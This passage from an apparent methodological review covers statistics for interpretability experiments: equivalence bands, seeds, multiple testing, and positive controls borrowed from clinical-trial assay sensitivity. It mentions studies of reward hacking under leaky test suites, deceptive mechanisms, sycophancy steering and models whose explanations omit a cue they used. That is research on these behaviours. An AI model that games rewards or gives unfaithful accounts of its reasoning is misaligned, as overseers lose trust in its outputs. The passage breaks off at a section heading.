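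When the right grouping is debatable, researchers can try more than one. *SameFact* (2026) compares models' responses to the same safety facts in different interfaces. It resamples matched pairs for its main intervals and, as a check, resamples 43 template families. The main ordering of effects was stable under both.

When there are few groups, *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) recommends cut-offs from the t distribution, and warns that groups of very unequal size can leave fewer degrees of freedom than one would expect from the number of groups. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which had only 12 groups, used simulations instead of formulas. It added effects of various sizes to simulated data, ran the planned test 1,000 times at each size, and took the size at which the test rejected zero 80% of the time. For one set of effects, none of the sizes it tried was large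 enough to reach 80%.

### Seeds, directions and models

The unit of analysis also determines what the conclusion is about.

| Unit | What a fresh draw would change | What the interval supports claims about |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | The sentences | This model, on sentences of this kind |
| Random direction | The control edits | Arbitrary edits of this size at this place |
| Training seed | The starting weights and often the data order | Models trained by this recipe |
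| Model | Architecture, data and training | The group of models from which these came |

A large sample of one unit, such as prompts, can't make up for a small sample of another, such as seeds. Suppose the researcher retrains her model with five seeds, and the true average drop varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.15. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error across seeds is 0.067. The 95% cut-off for five observations is 2.78, so the interval extends 0.186 on each side of the estimate. It fits inside the band only if the estimate is within 0.014 of zero.

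She doesn't need multiple training seeds if her claim is about one released model. Most researchers can't retrain a large model five times, so a narrower claim is a reasonable alternative. Dahiya and Blondin made the broader claim, about the training recipe, where they had the resources to test it. They checked nine more training runs of the smallest model and found accuracy below chance in every one, which is evidence about the recipe that more prompts could not have provided.

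In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied training rather than internal mechanisms and treated each seed as one data point. Zhang trained a small coding model with rewards from either of two sets of software tests, one of which accepts some wrong programs, to see whether the looser tests made the model worse at new tasks. Zhang had set a limit of 1.5 percentage points on the drop in performance. With five seeds per version, the average drop was 0.20 points and its one-sided 95% upper bound was 0.75, half the limit. Zhang describes this as a bounded effect, not as evidence of no effect.

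Each model attempted 292 new tasks eight times, but those thousands of attempts came from only five pairs of training runs. With five pairs, an exact test that flips the sign of each pair's difference has 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, so its p-value can't go below 1/32, or about 0.031, and can't reach the 0.025 that corresponds to a 95% interval.

Zhang later ran three new seeds for twice as long in two other model families, to see whether training gradually favoured programs that passed only the looser tests. Zhang measured how often all the rewarded attempts at a task failed the stricter tests. The minimum detectable slopes were 0.43 and 1.0 percentage points per 100 steps, so Zhang called growth refuted in one family and undetected in the other. The 90% intervals are more informative. Their upper ends are 0.31 and 0.75 points per 100 steps, or rises of about 2.5 and 6 points over 800 steps.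 Zhang also notes that the new runs reused the same 250 training tasks, so they provide no evidence about other tasks.

The eight seeds in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) support a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Basavaraj and Kumar trained three versions of a small language model with eight seeds. The first was unmodified, the second learned to remove part of each attention head's output along a direction computed from the current token, and the third did the same along a fixed random direction. Removing the token's direction lowered the model's prediction error by 0.0029. Removing the random direction raised it by 0.0011, with a 95% interval from −0.0003 to 0.0024, and they concluded that the random version "does not differ from baseline".

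That interval extends to a harm almost as large as the benefit they found. They had not set a band. A band of ±0.0015, about half the benefit, would have required roughly 19 seeds even if the true effect were zero. They planned 12 seeds but ran 8, which raised the minimum detectable effect by 22%. They calculated it as 0.00215 using a multiplier of 2.9, but with eight seeds the t distribution gives a multiplier of about 3.3 and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.0024.

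Each head also had one random direction that stayed the same in all eight seeds, so the interval describes retraining with those directions, and a fresh set might behave differently. The main finding doesn't depend on the random version being harmless, because a direct comparison of the two modified versions showed a difference of 0.0040 (p = 0.0018). That comparison is still specific to these random directions.

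Models are the hardest unit to sample. Members of one family share much of their training data and architecture, so ten of them may count as far fewer than ten independent models. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports results separately for its two models instead of pooling them, which is sensible because two models provide little evidence about models in general.

### Several bands at once

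A researcher may want to test ten attention heads against the same band. If she claims that all ten are negligible, she can test each at 5% without correcting for multiple tests, because she can make the claim falsely only by wrongly passing a head that matters. But requiring all ten to pass lowers the power. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 387 prompts instead of 215.

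If she instead wants to list whichever heads pass, each head she tests could add a false claim. With a Bonferroni correction, she would test each head at 0.5%, which corresponds to a 99% interval and requires 372 prompts for 80% power on each head. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) applies the same correction to its two main comparisons, giving each a 97.5% interval.

Holm's method controls the same error rate as Bonferroni, never rejects fewer hypotheses, and can reject more. With ten hypotheses, it compares the smallest p-value with α/10, the next with α/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* uses it within each family of planned hypotheses.

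### Bands too narrow for any method

*When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (Hait, 2026) derives a limit that applies to every method, so a better test would not get around these sample sizes. The limit depends on λ = Δ/s, the band's half-width in standard errors, which is 2 with 100 prompts and 4 with 400.

Suppose a method must separate effects no larger than (1 − ε)Δ from effects of at least (1 + ε)Δ. With ε = 0.5, this means separating drops of at most 0.10 from drops of at least 0.30. The method can err by calling a small effect important or a large one negligible. In large samples, the sum of its two worst error rates can't be lower than

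2 × [1 − Φ(ελ)]

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The proof considers only the two closest effects, which are 2ελ standard errors apart. The best possible rule puts its cut-off halfway between them and errs with probability 1 − Φ(ελ) on each side.

A rule that ignored the data and always gave the same verdict would have error rates that sum to 1. The lowest possible sum is 0.32 with 100 prompts and 0.05 with 400. Separating an effect of 0.18 from one of 0.22 takes more data. The lowest possible sum is then 0.69 with 400 prompts, and reaching 0.05 takes about 9,600. The researcher's three-way rule keeps its error rates low in such cases by returning "undecided".

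If researchers narrow the band's half-width in proportion to 1/√n as they collect more data, λ in the formula stays the same and the extra prompts don't lower the limit. If they narrow it faster, the limit rises towards 1. Hait's proof assumes independent observations, a single measured quantity and a band fixed beforehand, so it doesn't directly cover clustered templates. It also covers only sampling error, and adding prompts won't fix an experiment that can't detect the mechanism.

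Adding prompts doesn't always make a test of zero better at finding important effects, either. One of Hait's illustrations uses the same half-width and spread as the running example, and assumes that the true effects of many components are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 95.5% of those effects lie inside the band. Among significant results, that share falls to about 82% near 98 prompts, then climbs back towards 95.5% as more prompts make almost every effect significant.

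## Checking that the experiment could have shown an effect

Suppose the researcher in the running example tested 400 prompts and found an average drop of 0.04, with the whole interval inside ±0.20. This result bounds the effect that her code measured. It is evidence about how the model handles grammatical number only if a direction that mattered would probably have put the interval outside the band.

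Likelihoods make this precise. If the direction contributes nothing, a design with 80% power puts the interval inside the band with probability 0.80. If the direction contributes 0.20 or more, the probability is at most 0.05, the error rate of the equivalence test. Inclusion is then at least 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as probable if the direction contributes nothing. A researcher who started with even odds between the two would end up at least 94% confident that the direction contributes nothing. (With the stricter 95% interval, the error rate is 0.025 and the ratio is at least 32.)

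These figures assume that the whole experimental setup works, including the choice of layer and token position and the code that edits the activation and scores the output. If the setup cannot detect an effect, the expected measured effect is zero whatever the direction does. The interval then fits inside the band with probability 0.80 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the result provides no evidence about the direction's effect.

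In practice she is somewhere in between. If the instrument works with probability w, the ratio for a contribution of exactly 0.20 is

0.80 / [0.05w + 0.80(1 − w)]

This ratio is about 1.9 at even odds (w = 0.50), 6.4 if w is 0.90 and 9.1 if w is 0.95. At even odds, more prompts barely help, because the ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − w), which is 2, even with unlimited data. An interval inside the band should also make her more suspicious of the instrument, because dead instruments nearly always produce that result. If she started with even odds on both questions, it raises the probability of a dead instrument from 50% to 65%.

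A researcher who uses well-tested code at a familiar site can reasonably put w at 0.95 and so has fairly strong evidence without a further check. Many experiments, though, use a new direction, site or model, where a w that high is harder to justify without a sensitivity check. If a working instrument passes the check 95% of the time and a broken one passes 5% of the time, a pass raises w from 0.50 to 0.95.

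### Assay sensitivity in clinical trials

Drug researchers face the same problem when they try to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. Similar results could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan addressed this in ICH E10, a guideline on choosing control groups. An international committee endorsed it in July 2000, and the FDA issued it in the United States. The European Medicines Agency's page for the guideline, *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*, still lists it as the current version.

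The guideline's term is assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference between treatments demonstrates this ability, but when a trial finds them similar, its sponsors have to show that similar trials in the past regularly told effective drugs from ineffective ones, and that the new trial matched those in its patients, doses, measurements and conduct. For depression and anxiety, sponsors often can't meet the first condition, because well-run trials often fail to show that even standard drugs accepted as effective beat a placebo.

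The guideline also warns that researchers who hope to find that two drugs are similar have less incentive to avoid mistakes that hide a difference than researchers who hope to find one, because the drugs look more alike when patients skip their pills. But mistakes that only add noise make similarity harder to claim, because they widen the interval. Like skipped pills, an ablation at the wrong token position shrinks the measured effect, often without adding noise, so it helps a researcher who expects a negligible result.

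Where possible, the FDA recommends a trial with three groups: one takes the new drug, one takes a drug known to work, and one takes a placebo. A difference between the known drug and the placebo shows that this trial could detect an effect, without relying on earlier trials. In an ablation experiment, the grammatical-number direction takes the place of the new drug, and a matched random control takes the place of the placebo. Many interpretability experiments already include these two, but fewer include a positive control, the equivalent of the known drug.

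### When a constant answer of zero passes

Social scientists have started to use language models to predict how people will respond to an intervention, such as a message about climate change, and they validate the predictions with equivalence tests against human results. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) measured how much of the apparent success in such a validation could be achieved by an instrument that never registers an effect. They reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from an archive of 70 survey experiments. A prediction counted as matching the human effect if the 90% interval for the difference between the predicted and human effects lay within ±0.20 standard deviations.

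GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons. A "zero reference", which always predicts no effect, passed on 42 of those 58. Shao and colleagues calculated that a simulation with no real response, but as much noise as GPT-4, would be expected to pass about 61 times. The number of passes was therefore no evidence that GPT-4 responded to the interventions.

Yet GPT-4 did respond, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the human effects. The evidence that it responded came from the 84 comparisons where the zero reference failed because the human effect was too large or too uncertain. GPT-4 passed 16 of these, while a simulation with no response would have passed 1.58 on average. This reanalysis was exploratory, but the excess persisted in every alternative version that Shao and colleagues tried.

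The researcher in the running example can't sort her results in this way. Her band is centred on zero, and so are the results a dead instrument would give. Better planning makes this worse, because anything that makes a truly negligible effect more likely to pass also makes a dead instrument more likely to pass. She needs a separate run to show that her experiment can detect an effect.

### The gain of an experiment

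An instrument can also work partially. Gain is the share of a mechanism's true contribution that the experiment registers, so

measured effect = gain × true contribution

Suppose the researcher builds an artificial signal into her model, along another direction at the same layer, and connects it to the verb logits. The signal raises the average logit difference by 2.0, so ablating that direction with her own code should lower it by 2.0. If the code lowers it by only 0.2, the gain is 0.2/2.0 = 0.1.

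She divides the measured effect by the gain to estimate the mechanism's contribution. This changes the 90% interval for the grammatical-number direction from −0.04 to 0.12 into about −0.4 to 1.2. The original interval fitted inside the ±0.20 band, but the new one extends far beyond both edges. The direction could be contributing more than a quarter of the clean logit difference of 4.0.

She could instead multiply the band by the gain, which narrows it to ±0.02 on the measured scale. Fitting an interval inside a band ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many prompts, about 21,400 instead of 215. If the gain is zero, no number of prompts is enough.

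To make this correction, she has to know the control's true contribution from a source other than the experiment she is checking. In this example, she got it by comparing the model with and without the signal. The gain is also an estimate. If the control's drop of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.05, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.05 to 0.15, and at the lower end the direction's contribution could be as high as 2.4. If the interval for the control's drop includes zero, the data put no upper limit on the direction's contribution. The correction also requires the gain to be the same for large and small contributions.

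The hardest assumption to justify is that the gain carries over from the control to the target. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, show that this can fail badly when only the setting changes. They inserted a paragraph about a financial risk into company filings and measured how much it changed a language model's judgment of whether to sell the stock. In a filing of 2,000 tokens, the paragraph raised the probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. They then lengthened the filing with unrelated text. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the effect became indistinguishable from that of inserting neutral text, although the model could still retrieve the paragraph's facts when asked. Across seven levels of severity, the range of the model's responses shrank by a factor of 5.6.

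A researcher who had checked her experiment on short filings would have found it sensitive, then wrongly concluded from the long ones that the model treats such risks as unimportant. The size of the effect depends on the model as well as the length of the filing. The largest open-weight model that Liu and Liu tested still showed an effect of 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens. A positive control should therefore use the same model, prompts, site and edit as the target where possible.

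### Four ways to build a sensitivity check

| Check | What the researcher does | What success supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted effect | Builds in a signal of known size and runs the same procedure on it | The whole procedure at that size, with an estimate of the gain | Whether the model's own mechanism responds as the planted one does |
| Known-positive model or task | Runs the procedure where other evidence has established an effect | That the procedure and its pass rule can succeed | Smaller effects, and any model or site that differs |
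| Output-aligned direction | Edits the same site along a direction that favours one answer's logit over the other's | The position, the scaling and the scoring code | Whether later layers would use the mechanism's signal from that site |
| Dose series | Repeats the edit at several strengths | If the output changes steadily, that the edit reaches it | If the output doesn't change, whether the edit works at all |

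Shi and colleagues, for example, used known-positive models when they tested two built-in circuits. Because someone had designed those circuits, a test that rejected them would have been suspect.

### SteerCheck's planted directions and language controls

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) make the most thorough use of these checks in *STEERCHECK*, an audit of steering. They took a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, from agreeing with users who are wrong. They compared its effect with those of 960 control directions from three families, adjusting each direction's strength so that all of them disturbed the model's output on unrelated text by about the same amount. The first family was fully random. The second was random within the part of activation space where activations vary most. They built the third from the same pairs of prompts as the steering direction, after randomly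 reversing which prompt in each pair counted as positive.

To pass the audit, the direction had to beat all three families on both its average effect and its seventh-lowest effect among 128 test items. The second requirement was meant to catch cases where steering backfired, which a good average could hide. The direction failed because its average effect beat only the first two families and its seventh-lowest effect beat none.

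A test this strict might be impossible to pass. Luo and colleagues write that "a negative audit is uninterpretable until the gate is shown to be passable". They therefore ran the test on an easier case, steering a model to continue English text in French, which they had specified before seeing its results. Qwen3-14B and a second model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, both passed in full.

These passes show that success is possible, but they are weak evidence that the original audit was sensitive. Switching languages is a drastic change, and a test that detects it could still miss a modest one. The language test in Qwen3-14B also used layer 20 instead of layer 28, 512 test items instead of 128, and a redesigned third family. Under the FDA's standard, a sponsor would have to explain why sensitivity carries over despite such differences. In addition, none of the passes held when the assumptions behind the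 random comparison were slightly relaxed.

The planted directions are more informative about size. Luo and colleagues calculated the gradient of the outcome, which is the direction in which a small push changes the outcome fastest. They mixed it with a random direction at right angles to it, so they could set the alignment, the cosine between the planted direction and the gradient, to any value. They tried seven alignments from 0.02 to 0.20, and counted an alignment as detected if at least three of four versions exceeded the 95th percentile of all three control families.

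Among the planted directions, only those with an alignment of 0.20 passed. The real steering direction had an alignment of about 0.15, and planted directions at that level failed, so the audit's failure on the average effect is hardly surprising.

The insensitivity came largely from the third control family. Reversing pairs at random often left much of the original direction intact, so these controls often contained much of the effect under test, which made the experiment less sensitive. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the original direction, and all four that beat the steering direction had cosines above 0.8. When Luo and colleagues compared the planted directions with the fully random family alone, the average effect became detectable at an alignment between 0.05 and 0.07, even under the audit's stricter threshold.

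The planted directions also show that the gain can change with the size of the effect. Raising the alignment tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, multiplied the average effect by only 2.5. This is partly because fully random directions already had an average effect of 1.12, but subtracting that from both averages only raises the ratio to about 5.4. A researcher who calibrated her experiment on a large effect and assumed a constant gain would misjudge a small effect.

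Luo and colleagues didn't calibrate the requirement on the seventh-lowest effect, so the sensitivity of the full audit is unknown. They therefore describe its result as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence that the direction has no specific effect. Under their protocol, researchers should always plant directions of known alignment and report the smallest alignment they can detect before reaching a negative conclusion.

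### An output-aligned direction at the same site

An output-aligned direction is much easier to build. A language model computes each token's logit by comparing its last activation with a stored vector for that token. Subtracting token B's vector from token A's gives a direction, and adding it to the activation raises A's logit relative to B's.

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) included such a check in a study of how descriptions of pain and pleasure affect a model's choices. They asked Gemma-2-9B-it to choose 1, 2 or 3 to maximise its points, and told it that one of the choices would bring pain or pleasure. Their outcome was the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", which averaged 1.25 without steering. They found a direction for pain and pleasure by subtracting the average activation on pain prompts from the average on pleasure prompts. They then added multiples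 of this direction at the final token after layer 15.

Steering with the pain-pleasure direction raised the logit difference by 0.94 at a strength of 200 and lowered it by 1.56 at −200. Between −2 and 2, the logit difference hardly changed. Steering at the same place with the output-aligned direction raised it by 49.8 and lowered it by 59.2, and near zero each unit of strength added about 0.41. The small effects of the pain-pleasure direction therefore can't be due to a disconnected edit or a scoring error.

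Bianco and Shiller call this a sanity check and say that the output-aligned direction is "analytically guaranteed" to work. That guarantee holds for steering immediately before the model computes its logits, but they steered 26 layers earlier. The later layers could have weakened or reversed the effect, so the result was a little more informative than they suggest.

But an output-aligned push doesn't provide a gain for the pain-pleasure direction. The push can reach the logits directly, without any later layer processing it, whereas a signal about pain has to influence the choice through later components that use it. Dividing 0.94 by 49.8 would therefore compare effects that travel through the network by different routes. In the running example, a push along the difference between the vectors for "are" and "is" would show that the researcher's code edits the right token, but not that later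 layers use information about grammatical number from that layer.

The steering check also tests only steering. Bianco and Shiller replaced the whole activation at the same site with an average from pain or pleasure prompts, and the logit difference changed by exactly 0.00. The steering check doesn't show whether that replacement was applied but made no difference, or never took effect. Patching in an activation from a prompt with a different answer would have been a better test.

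### Whether a flat dose series is enough

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) uses a dose series to defend a largely negative result. Xun studied Pythia models of six sizes, each at eight points during training. From the earliest point, a probe could read the target variable from the activations almost perfectly. Xun then steered along the probe's direction and compared the change in the answer's score with the changes produced by random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage, the effect was less than two standard deviations from the random average. Xun calls these results "null-equivalent" and concludes that directions good for monitoring a model are mostly useless for controlling it.

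Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every steering strength tested in these 43 cases, and argues that this "rules out an under-powered edit", meaning steering too weak to show an effect.

A flat dose series alone can't show that the experiment could have detected an effect. If the gain is zero, the measured effect is zero at every dose. In the running example, ablating the direction at the wrong token position would have no effect whether the researcher removed a quarter of it, half of it or all of it. ICH E10 makes the same point: a dose-response trial that finds no difference raises the question of assay sensitivity, like any other negative trial. The random directions don't help either, because an experiment that can't detect any effect would show none for them too.

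The range of strengths tested also matters. If Bianco and Shiller had stopped at a strength of 2, they would have seen a flat series and might have reported no effect, but at 200 the same direction moved the logit difference by about 1. Over the whole range, the average change was only about 0.006 per unit of strength, which is too small to see at low strengths.

In Xun's experiment, the size of a fixed push relative to the model's typical activation also changed greatly during training. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of 1 was about 26 times the typical size at the start of training and less than half of it at the end.

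The best reason to doubt the negative conclusion in the larger models is Xun's report of how small an effect the experiment could resolve. The noise floor, the typical size of a random direction's effect, was 0.029 and 0.033 in the two largest models, while the largest steering effect anywhere in the study was 0.016. By Xun's own rule, effects below the floor are unresolved. That description is more accurate than "null-equivalent", because falling within two standard deviations of the random average is a non-significant result, and Xun set no band to test for equivalence.

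Some of the evidence suggests that the instrument works. The effect exceeded two standard deviations in five combinations, and chance alone would produce about two such combinations. Xun also checked the instruments against what the study calls a "golden standard" before collecting the main data. But the reply to the objection that the steering was too weak depends on the flat curves, and a positive control would answer it more directly. If an output-aligned or planted direction had produced a rising curve at the same sites and strengths, the flat curves for the probe's direction would be much better evidence that the models don't use that direction.

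### Setting the pass criterion in advance

The criterion for passing a sensitivity check belongs in the same written record as the band. Otherwise the researcher could accept a weak result or dismiss a failed control as badly designed.

Requiring only that the control show a significant effect is too lenient. The planted signal that registered 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05 would easily pass, since it is four standard errors from zero, yet its gain of 0.1 made the main result almost useless. Shao and colleagues had a similar problem in a preregistered test of several language models on two climate-message experiments. To check responsiveness, they required that people who had underestimated public support the most should revise their estimates upwards the most. Because the check tested only the sign of this relationship, three open-weight models passed it on one of the experiments even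 though the relationship was only 18% to 25% as strong as in the human data.

It is better to require a minimum gain, which the researcher can calculate from her plan. With 400 prompts and a 95% interval, she has 80% power if the band on the measured scale is at least (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.05 = 0.162. Her band is 0.20 on the mechanism's scale, so she needs a gain of at least 0.162/0.20 = 0.81. She could require the lower end of the 95% interval for the gain to be at least 0.81.

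Suppose the experiment now measures the planted signal of 2.0 as 1.8, with a standard error of 0.05. The gain is 0.90, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.95, so the control passes. The 95% interval for the grammatical-number direction was −0.058 to 0.138. Dividing its upper end by 0.85, the least favourable value in the gain's interval, gives 0.16, which is still inside the band.

A signal of 2.0 is ten times the smallest effect that matters to her, and SteerCheck's planted directions are a reason not to assume that smaller signals have the same gain. But a signal of 0.20 is hard to measure. With 400 prompts and the same spread, the interval for its gain would extend about 0.49 on each side, so even a perfect instrument would usually fail her criterion. It would need about 2,660 prompts to pass half the time. A reasonable compromise is to plant signals of several sizes, such as 0.5, 1.0 and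 2.0, and check that the gain doesn't fall as the signals get smaller.

Luo and colleagues required 90% power in a simulation before running their audit, and this criterion worked as intended. The simulation reached only 88.7% with 199 control directions per family, so they stopped and increased the number. In a separate experiment with artificially inserted effects, their first detection rule found only 6 of 18. The revised rule found all 18 and correctly rejected the 6 cases with no effect, but these were the same 24 cases that had exposed the problem with the first rule. The perfect score therefore probably overstates how well the revised rule would do on new cases, and the rule needs more testing.

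The researcher should also record what she will do if the control fails. She can repair the instrument and repeat the check with a fresh planted signal before running the target again. If she can't repair it, she can still report that the measured drop lies inside ±0.20, but not that the direction's contribution is negligible.

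## Recognising an experiment that cannot see the mechanism

If a positive control fails, the researcher has to find out why before she can repair the experiment. The usual causes give a small average with a narrow interval, just as a negligible effect would, rather than crashing her code or giving absurd values. Most also leave another trace, such as hundreds of exact zeros or a model that already refuses nearly every request. Backup pathways and effects that cancel out can produce a small average even when the positive control has passed.

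### Outcomes that are too coarse

If the researcher had recorded only which verb form the model preferred, a fall in the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.0 would have counted as an effect of exactly zero, even though the fall was five times her half-width.

Eftekharizadeh (2026) met this problem in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of how language models explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. To test whether the model used the cue anyway while explaining itself, Eftekharizadeh edited the activations along a direction that encoded which option the cue named.

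The models wrote their explanations by always choosing the token with the highest score. An edit that raises another token's score without making it the highest leaves the text unchanged. The effect on the text was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 measurements in Qwen3-1.7B, and in 2,975 of 2,988 and 1,987 of 2,010 in the other two models. When every measurement in a set is zero, a bootstrap can only redraw zeros, so it returns an interval of [0, 0]. That interval fits inside any band, but as Eftekharizadeh points out, it reflects rounding and is not evidence of equivalence.

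A long run of exact zeros should therefore make a researcher suspicious. It can also mean that the edit never reached the model. Eftekharizadeh ruled this out with one deliberately large edit, which changed the text. This doesn't show that the ordinary edit was strong enough to change it.

The remedy is to measure a continuous outcome. Eftekharizadeh also measured next-token probabilities just before the explanation began, on a scale where 1 is the shift caused by changing the option in the cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, one edit hardly ever changed the text but had an effect of 0.0028 on this scale, with an interval from 0.0022 to 0.0035. Unlike [0, 0], this result gives the size of the effect and its uncertainty. The effect is tiny, and a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it.

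Low numerical precision can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values around 20 are 0.125 apart, which is more than half the half-width in the running example. Eftekharizadeh calculated score differences in a 32-bit format for this reason.

### Positions where a positive control looks random

A measurement can also be precise but taken in the wrong place. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures from a research programme on how models decide to refuse harmful requests. In one, the question was whether the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, lies inside a three-dimensional "moral subspace" built from directions that track moral content. The measure was the share of a direction's length that lies inside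 the subspace.

As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out each moral direction in turn and measured how much of it lay in the space spanned by the others. At the last token before the model's reply, these directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). Since known moral directions scored low at that token, a low score for the refusal direction there would not have been evidence that refusal is separate from morality.

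The cause was that activations at that token vary in only a few dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λs are the variances along the activations' principal axes. If ten axes had equal variance and the rest had none, the ratio would be 10. Here it was 14.7, compared with 40 or more at the tokens of the request itself. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a three-dimensional subspace captures on average 3/14.7 of a random direction's squared length, so a typical random direction scores about √(3/14.7) = 0.45. The moral directions scored about the same as typical random ones.

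The researcher can catch this by running her positive control and her random controls at the exact position she plans to use, and moving elsewhere if their scores overlap. A low participation ratio is a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself rule out a position. The ratio was also low at the equivalent token in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, but the positive control scored 0.53 against 0.48 for the random directions, so the position was still usable.

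Sometimes the random controls hide the mechanism. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance in the activations. Random directions drawn to match that variance nearly all pointed along this coordinate, and their 95th percentile rose to 0.92. Almost any direction would fall inside a control band that wide. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39, which made the random directions a useful comparison again.

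### Outcomes with no room to move

Reblitz-Richardson also patched activations between matched requests and measured the resulting shift along the model's refusal direction. The shift was −0.083 in OLMo. In Llama-3.1-8B, some shifts were positive and others negative, with a median of 0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

The patch was working in Llama, although the result made it look broken, because it consistently changed the model's moral judgement of the request. Llama already refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful requests, so its refusal score had almost no room to move. The scatter also grew as the requests became more severe and refusal came closer to its limit.

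More data would have made this mistake more convincing. With 400 independent prompts and a standard deviation of 0.31, the standard error would be about 0.016, so an average near zero would look like a precise null result. Before running more pairs, Reblitz-Richardson calculated that no feasible number would settle the planned comparison. It is better to choose requests that the model refuses about half the time, so that the refusal rate can rise or fall.

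GPT-OSS-20B refuses most requests either nearly always or almost never, so few are borderline. Reblitz-Richardson tried to change its decisions by writing the start of its reasoning for it. Starting with reasons to refuse made it refuse all 7 acceptable requests, but starting with reasons to comply didn't make it comply with any of 7 harmful ones. A score for this asymmetry was 1.0, its maximum, and the interval had zero width because resampling 0 out of 7 can only give 0.

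That interval was far too narrow. By the rule of three, if something never happens in n trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, which is 43% for 0 out of 7 (an exact calculation gives 35%). When Reblitz-Richardson tried a graded series of reasons to comply, the strong ones reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat.

A continuous outcome did not solve the problem here. The activations moved steadily towards compliance as the reasons got stronger, but they moved just as far along about one in five random directions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore relied on the reversed refusals.

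### Edits made after the model has decided

A later layer may no longer use the information that the researcher edits. When Reblitz-Richardson patched out harmful content in Llama, the refusal score changed by −0.12 at layer 8, −0.11 at layer 12 and −0.20 at layer 14, but by only −0.014 at layer 16. The refusal decision was probably determined before layer 16, so a researcher who tested only that layer might have wrongly concluded that harmful content has a negligible effect on Llama's refusals.

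The choice of layer also distorted a comparison between models. At layer 16, Llama seemed much easier to push towards refusal than away from it, and its asymmetry score differed from OLMo's by 1.03. At layer 12, where patching still worked in both models, the difference was 0.26.

Testing several layers reveals the problem, but picking the layer where the target has the largest effect would exaggerate that effect. Eftekharizadeh avoided this by picking the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, before looking at any edit's outcome. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that this rule favours early layers near the cue's own tokens (layers 2 and 3 in two of the models), where the information is easy to read whether or not the model later uses it.

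The researcher in the running example would do better to choose the layer with a positive control. She can patch the whole activation from a plural prompt into a matching singular one, one layer at a time, and see where this still changes the verb. If replacing the whole activation at her chosen layer and token has no effect, ablating one direction there can't show much. She should then run the main experiment on prompts she didn't use to choose the layer.

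### Positive controls that backfire

A positive control can fail because of a fault in the control itself. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from work on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often label a feature by what tends to appear when it is active, and the paper used the next token that was most over-represented at those moments. It then ablated each feature to test whether predictions worsened more for that token than for others. This happened for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of matched controls.

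The other 55% might have had no specific effect, or they might have had one that the test missed. To find out which, the paper ablated the gradient of the token's logit, a direction that should have a specific effect.

| Model and layer | Directions tested | Effect detected | Effect in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 94 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 110 | 100% | 0% |
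| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 7% | 93% |

The test's sensitivity at layer 8 of Pythia-410M is unknown. Its detection rate there is very low, but the control usually didn't produce the effect that the test was supposed to detect. In 93% of cases (last column), ablating the gradient direction harmed predictions of the chosen token less than predictions elsewhere.

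One possible reason is that a gradient describes the effect of a small change to the activation, whereas ablation removes the activation's entire component along the gradient. If that component is negative, removing it raises the token's logit instead of lowering it.

The paper used the control only where fewer than 10% of effects had the wrong sign, which left the two Pythia-160M layers. The test detected 90% of the directions in those layers. This is probably an overestimate, because the paper used the same score to select layers and to decide whether an effect counted as detected. A researcher can write down the expected sign of the control's effect beforehand and treat a reversed effect as a failed control.

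*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also tested activating features where they were normally silent. This had the expected effect for 100 of the 222 features that ablation hadn't supported. The paper had no matched controls for this edit, so some of the 100 may reflect general disruption. Still, a feature may be able to influence a prediction even if the model can make that prediction without it.

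### Edits that are too small or in only one place

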